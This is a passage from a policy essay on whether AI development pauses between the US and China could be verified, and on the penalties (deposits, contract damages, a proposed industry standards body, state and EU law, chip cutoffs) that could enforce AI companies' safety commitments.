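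A follower that overtakes a paused leader also may not gain anything. In the main case, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, even if it notices nothing and pauses for the full three years. Breaking out therefore makes sense for the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for a cyberattack.

Even enough monitoring to deter cheating doesn't guarantee a pause, because racing is still the best response to a rival who races. At the start, with the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country facing a racing rival gets a payoff of about 0.73 by pausing and 1.0 by racing, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. At that level, cheating on a compliant rival is exactly as good as complying, so any doubt that the rival will comply makes racing the better choice.

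Extra monitoring creates an assurance game, in which each country is willing to pause if it is confident enough, though not certain, that the other will too. If the countries buy as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for, the follower needs to be only 36% confident at the start that the leader will pause. The required confidence rises to 60% at month 12 and 100% at month 18.9. But that much monitoring uses up everything the countries gain by pausing, so they have little reason to sign.

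### When inspections are themselves a threat

Gan counts the cost of monitoring in resources. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think inspection budgets are usually negligible compared with the costs of arming and war. They see what inspectors learn while checking as the main obstacle to arms control.

A deal is possible only if some level of access reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspecting side could be given enough access to see a breach immediately. It would then respond just as it would have without a deal, so the cheating side would gain nothing by signing first.

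Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them and rivals had time to respond. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections because inspectors might discover how low its military stocks were, which would have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

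Iraq blocked inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office in charge of his personal security, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons.

The 1987 missile treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. It devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles at a factory's exit without revealing the design of permitted ones. The trusted computer cluster described earlier would do something similar for AI by answering "match" or "no match".

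Coe and Vaynman chose three settings that differ widely in period, weapons and countries to see how broadly their theory applies. Three are too few to show how often secrecy is the decisive obstacle, although the arms races in them account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The argument applies well to AI because the same chips serve civilian and military users, as aircraft factories did, and a data centre may hold a company's best model alongside a government's secrets. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) estimate that checking would add only 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a data centre. If that is right, governments are more likely to refuse inspections to protect secrets than to avoid the expense, although searching for hidden sites would cost extra.

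Leaks would also shorten the follower's catch-up time, which Gan puts at 12 months, or 14.9 if the rate of diffusion is halved. Inspections that exposed the leader's methods would therefore shorten the window they were supposed to protect. Research on verification could reduce both the security concerns and the costs, as *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts.

### Could a five-year pause hold?

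The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Gan summarises it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

The 18.9 months in Gan's main case is less than a third of that five-year pause. With the other inputs unchanged, the same equations give 60 months if monitoring costs about a sixth as much, or if compute doubles roughly every 15 months instead of every six.

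But Plan A would also make a breakout much slower than in the main case. Each country would track at least 98.5% of the other's chips and audit the data centres that house them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

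Gan's equations can produce a similar result only if the hidden stock stays small. The table shows how long a secret programme would need to match 12 months of progress by a full-speed one, if the two countries start at the same level.

| Secret programme's share of full-speed research compute | If its stock of chips stays fixed | If its stock doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5%** | 141 months | 38 months |
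| **10%** | 55 months | 25 months |

With a fixed 1.5%, a breakout would take nearly 12 years, far longer than the five-year pause, but with a fixed 10% it could succeed before the pause ends. The plan therefore depends heavily on finding almost every existing chip and keeping new ones out of secret sites. Public tracking falls well short of this, since Epoch AI could trace only about 78% of frontier chips to an owner, but inspectors with access to manufacturers' sales records should do better.

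Plan A deals with the problem of secrets mostly by reducing how many there are. Research would be transparent, both countries would raise the permitted level of AI together, and everyone could use the resulting models. Inspectors would have less to steal, but the countries would also become more alike. That shortens the window in Gan's model, because the United States would be giving up the lead that would otherwise allow it more time to respond.

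A country could also break the agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and taking over its declared data centres. Its rival would know at once and could restart immediately, but both would then be racing with all the chips they had built since the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan to destroy that extra compute if the deal collapses. A government that had just expelled inspectors seems unlikely to allow this unless the means of destroying the chips were already in place.

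Better chips and algorithms steadily shrink the data centre needed to cheat. Astral Codex Ten expects such agreements to become impossible once the computers a university owns are enough to break them, and gives this as one reason to use the delay they provide within a few decades at most. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would restrict research that makes the agreement harder to verify. That could slow this trend, but a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

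## Penalties and who imposes them

Detecting breaches deters developers only if penalties follow. Suppose a company has promised to have every model reviewed before release, but skipping one review would earn it $100 million by getting the model out a month early. If it expects a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter it. Someone must also be willing to impose that penalty. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, sets the same two conditions for treaties between countries, which have no strong authority above them: a penalty must be big enough to deter, and countries must believe that it will be imposed.

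The table lists the main penalties, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Penalty | Who acts | Evidence | Speed | Does the punisher pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of reputation** | Customers, staff, investors, journalists | Anything public | Days | Little, unless an employee resigns |
| **Withdrawn cooperation** | The other parties | Whatever convinces them | Days | Yes, they lose the cooperation too |
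| **Forfeited deposit** | Whoever holds the money | A finding by a named assessor | Days or weeks | Hardly anything |
| **Contract damages** | A court or arbitrator | Proof of the breach and of the loss | Months or years | Legal costs |
| **Expulsion from a standards body** | The body's board | Audits and incident reports | Months | The body loses a member and its fees |
| **Legal liability** | Regulators, sometimes investors | Proof that would satisfy a court | Often years | Legal costs |
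| **Loss of chips or markets** | Governments | Often the government's own findings | At once, after the order | Yes, suppliers lose sales |

### Reputation and the record so far

Most of the promises AI companies have made since 2023 carry no penalty except embarrassment. When President Trump announced the White House accord in September 2026, he said AI firms should police themselves, as Mascellino reports. Embarrassment can only deter companies from breaking a promise if outsiders can tell who has broken one, and attempts to find out have shown that this is hard.

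The most thorough attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which divides the eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. It answers each question for 16 companies, using only what those companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

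The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company that protected its models well but disclosed nothing about it would score zero for security. A high score can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half of them made no models that produce either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation.

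The scores also depend on a few close judgments. The paper gives the average for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another, a difference of three answers out of 48 (three questions for each of 16 companies).

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies had described what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. The researchers suspect that the first signatories scored better because the commitments already suited the way they worked. The scores do show how little an outsider could confirm 17 months after the first companies signed.

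The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check in one respect because they set a deadline for publishing a safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories when the deadline passed in February 2025. No company got higher than a B−, and six got an F. The group found that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. The grades reflect both whether a company published a policy and the group's opinion of how good the policy was.

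METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records only whether companies have published a policy. It lists 12 that have, including Meta and xAI, and names others that made the Seoul commitments but have not yet published one. A company can therefore get off the second list by publishing a weak policy, but it needs a better policy to get a better grade from the Midas Project.

Neither check seems to have hurt any company much. Anthropic kept signing very large computing deals after it dropped its promise to pause. Its customers mostly choose a model for its quality, and a company that skips a precaution may have a better model to sell.

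Employees can do more harm by resigning, because a few hundred people have skills that every laboratory wants. The Straits Times reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that a former Google DeepMind researcher echoed the warning days later. But people who resign give up their salary and can no longer see what the company does next. These two were protesting against the race in general, so their departures don't show that staff would leave over a particular broken promise.

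### Withdrawing cooperation

If one party breaks an agreement, the others can punish it without asking anyone's permission. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for safety tests.

If developers punished a cheat by no longer warning it about newly discovered dangers, they would make an already careless developer more dangerous. They would do better to withdraw commercially useful benefits and keep sharing warnings. The harshest version of this penalty, in which the other developers go back to full speed, hurts everyone, and the threat is hard to believe when a disaster would harm them too.

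A developer that is cut off for cheating loses only what the other members were sharing with it. Developers currently share little, so that loss would not offset a $100 million gain from cheating. If an agreement gave its members something more valuable, such as access to a jointly funded testing centre, losing it would be a greater penalty. Members would also need legal advice before jointly cutting off a developer, because a joint boycott carries antitrust risk.

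### Deposits

Each party pays a deposit when it joins and gets it back if it keeps its promises, so nobody has to collect a fine from a company that refuses to pay. Alternatively, a bank could guarantee the sum and pay it out within days after a named assessor certifies that the company has broken the agreement.

In the example, a deposit of just over $200 million is enough if the assessor never accuses an honest company. Suppose the assessor catches half of all cheats but also wrongly condemns 10% of honest companies. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 40 percentage points, so the deposit has to exceed $250 million. An honest company would expect to lose about $25 million, which is a good reason not to join. By reducing wrongful penalties, clear terms and a right of appeal strengthen a deposit as much as increasing it would.

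Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested deposits in a laboratory game about paying for something that benefits a whole group. Each round worked as follows:

1. The players decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit.
2. If enough of them joined, the agreement took effect, and the members then chose whether to contribute as they had promised.
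3. Members who contributed got their deposits back, and members who didn't lost them.
4. If too few joined, everyone got their deposit back and contributed as much or as little as they liked.

With deposits, the groups earned nearly the maximum possible when the agreement needed every player to join. Deposits worked less well, and sometimes did harm, when it needed only some of them.

Barrett's example of ten polluting countries illustrates the difference between making members comply and getting countries to join. A country loses 3 by cutting its pollution, whatever the others do, so the threat of losing a deposit of slightly more than 3 is enough to make members comply. If the agreement takes effect only when all ten join, a country that refuses gets 0 instead of 15, so it joins. If three are enough, each member gets 1 and each outsider gets 6, so every country hopes that three others will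 join. The deposit doesn't change this, because outsiders haven't paid one.

Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that deposits raised contributions when players were unsure how much they stood to gain, and even when the deposits were too small to make cheating unprofitable. They think paying a deposit helped players coordinate, which would make sense in an assurance game. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that understood its own interests would forfeit a small deposit and cheat.

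In another experiment, McEvoy (2008) had coalition members pay for enforcement themselves. Contributions fell, partly because more members had to join before the coalition was worthwhile. In Barrett's example, three members gain 1 each, but if enforcement costs each of them 1.5, they each lose 0.5 and the coalition needs a fourth member. Many players also broke their promises. Contributions rose considerably when the coalition could form only if everybody joined.

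In *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, players could free-ride by staying out of an agreement or by joining it and cheating. Enforcing the promises of those who joined did not improve compliance unless joining was also enforced, in which case compliance rose a great deal. A similar problem arises in Han's model of institutional incentives, where a penalty that falls only on signatories discourages signing.

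### How far laboratory groups resemble AI developers

A handful of players with no authority over them, each tempted to rely on the others' contributions, is a reasonable model of the leading AI companies. The finding that everyone must join should apply even more strongly to these companies, because one careless developer can take the whole prize from the careful ones.

The biggest difference between the laboratory games and an agreement among AI developers is detection. In the laboratory, a computer records every contribution and returns or keeps each deposit automatically, while an AI company might dispute for months whether a prototype counted as a "model". Developers also differ in size and can only guess at the value of being first, whereas the players have similar resources and know the rules that determine their earnings.

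The stakes are even harder to reproduce in an experiment. A player who cheats gains a little money and plays again in the next round. A developer that expects breaking the agreement to give it lasting control of its industry would give up any deposit it could afford to make. Deposits therefore suit promises that developers would gain only modestly from breaking, such as admitting evaluators, reporting incidents on time or reviewing models before use. They would do little to deter a developer from secretly trying to win the race.

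### Contract damages

Without a deposit, the developers that kept to the contract would have to sue the one that broke it. Courts normally award what the breach cost the other side, so these developers would have to show how many customers they lost because a competitor released its model a month early. The public, which bore the risk, would usually have no claim under the contract.

A contract can set the sum owed for a breach in advance. American courts enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if its purpose is to punish. The drafters of a $250 million clause should therefore explain it as an estimate of the harm and not disclose any calculation of how much would deter a breach. A company could challenge the loss of a deposit on the same ground, but it would have to sue to recover money it had already lost.

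Arbitration is faster than a court and can keep trade secrets private. An arbitrator might need only two dates to decide whether a developer kept a promise about model reviews. Neither an arbitrator nor a court can provide a remedy if the contract violates competition law.

### Expulsion, and the plan for a standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body that would test the most powerful models. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier" and would update its tests perhaps every quarter. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could sell a frontier model in the United States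 only if it passed them. The body might also coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough.

Hassabis modeled his proposed watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's plan for a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, and with Altman's plan for a U.S.-led international forum. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped his watchdog would be operating before the end of the year.

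FINRA is a private organisation, and its members pay for it. Its power comes from federal law, which works in four steps:

1. A 1938 law allows associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator.
2. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA.
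3. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules.
4. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Expulsion from FINRA is a serious penalty because an expelled brokerage cannot keep serving the public. If brokerages could do so without being members, a firm that disliked a ruling could simply resign. Appeals protect members but delay the penalty. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

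FINRA has the law behind it, but critics still fault its enforcement. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to deserve the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding regulators too lenient.

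The Trump administration considered a body of this kind under the SEC, which Kahn describes as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations and supervise them. That authority covers securities, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before anyone could require AI developers to join.

The plan then lost its government component. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised Trump against the idea. A draft executive order stalled, and on 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not appear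 to have launched by early December.

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's AI centre. They did not expect to assess Meta or most open-source developers in the first round.

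The third job could be the most useful for enforcement. If the authority defined "independent evaluation" or "adequate safeguards", outsiders could judge whether a company had provided it. Accreditation also offers some control over auditors, since an auditor that overlooked breaches could lose its licence.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the plan did not specify what enforcement powers the authority would have. It could publish its findings, withdraw a certificate or, at most, expel a member, which would then be free of its rules. Expulsion would hurt a company only if large customers, insurers or governments insisted on the certificate. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, has more than 3,000 members and could easily do without one. An authority founded by three companies might lose a third of its income by expelling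 one of its founders.

Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one. Bengio also called for independent audits. The history of FINRA supports a compulsory scheme, because compulsory membership is what makes its penalties work. Kahn points out that even under compulsion, a government could still build a dangerous model for its own armed forces, since that model would never need permission to go on sale.

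### Laws that hold companies to their promises

A company can sometimes face legal action for breaking a promise that no law required it to make. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. In 2011, it accused Facebook of sharing information that users had been told they could keep private. Facebook accepted a binding order in 2012, violated it, and paid $5 billion in 2019. Penalties can therefore be large, but this one came eight years after the first accusation and only after a second offence.

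Liability for deception is poorly suited to enforcing AI safety promises. The deception has to matter to consumers, and a subscriber may not care whether a laboratory reviewed a prototype before its own staff used it. Investors can sue a listed company that misled them, but they must show that they lost money. Vague promises also carry less legal risk than precise ones, so the threat of a lawsuit encourages companies to promise less.

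#### State laws

California's SB 53 addresses that last problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and by forbidding misleading statements about whether they are doing so. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Breaking the promise in the example would therefore still be profitable unless a court treated one skipped review as hundreds of violations. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

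The California law holds developers to their own safety frameworks, so its strictness depends on how those frameworks are worded. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework was ambiguous about when those safeguards applied.

SB 53 also lets a developer revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Rivals that relied on the old promise might learn of the change only afterwards. Developers that write their agreement into their frameworks could prevent this by promising one another several months' notice of any change.

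#### The European code

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and stricter ones for the most powerful models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory can use the code to show that it is obeying the Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

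This arrangement fits what the experiments found, because a company that stays out of the code still has the underlying duties. The penalties are also much larger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which would deter a breach worth $100 million to the company even if the chance of paying the fine were only 7%. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

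Those are maximums, and the Commission is slow. In competition law, where it has long had similar powers, it fined Google over its shopping service in 2017, more than six years after opening the investigation. An AI company could release many generations of models in that time. The Act also does little about models that a company never offers in Europe.

#### Proposals in Congress

The United States had no equivalent federal law by the autumn of 2026. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI supported plans from members of both parties, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any of them before the end of the year.

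In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A court can issue such an order in days, so the penalty would be fast in an emergency. It would not work against most breaches of an agreement, because a skipped review rarely proves that catastrophe is imminent.

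The draft would also have overridden some state laws. If those included SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, the bill would have removed one of the few existing ways to enforce a promise, unless it replaced that duty with a similar one. Anthropic said the wording was too imprecise and that it would rewrite it.

### Losing chips or markets

Cutting a company off from parts it cannot replace works much faster than a fine. In 2017, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE admitted illegally shipping American technology to Iran and promised the US government it would discipline the employees involved. In April 2018, the government found that ZTE had paid most of them full bonuses, and it banned American firms from selling to the company. ZTE stopped its main operations in less than a month.

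The ban also hurt American suppliers. Acacia Communications, which had earned about 30% of its revenue from ZTE, lost around a third of its market value in a day. President Trump soon intervened on ZTE's behalf, and the ban ended in July, after three months. In exchange, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow as security for its good behaviour, and let a team of compliance monitors chosen by the US government work inside the company.

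An AI developer would be at least as vulnerable, because it needs a steady supply of advanced chips. But the United States used export controls against ZTE, and it has no equally simple way to stop an American company from buying chips at home. Cloud companies could refuse to serve a developer that broke an agreement, but some of them compete with the developers they serve. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic, so it would have commercial reasons both to find Anthropic in breach and to keep it as a customer.

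Withholding chips is an even weaker penalty between governments, because the United States already restricts chip sales to China. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by limiting exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need. The penalty would be easier to impose under a deal that released chips to China in monthly batches, each after a clean inspection report, because the United States would only have to stop sending them. But it could not take back chips it had already delivered.
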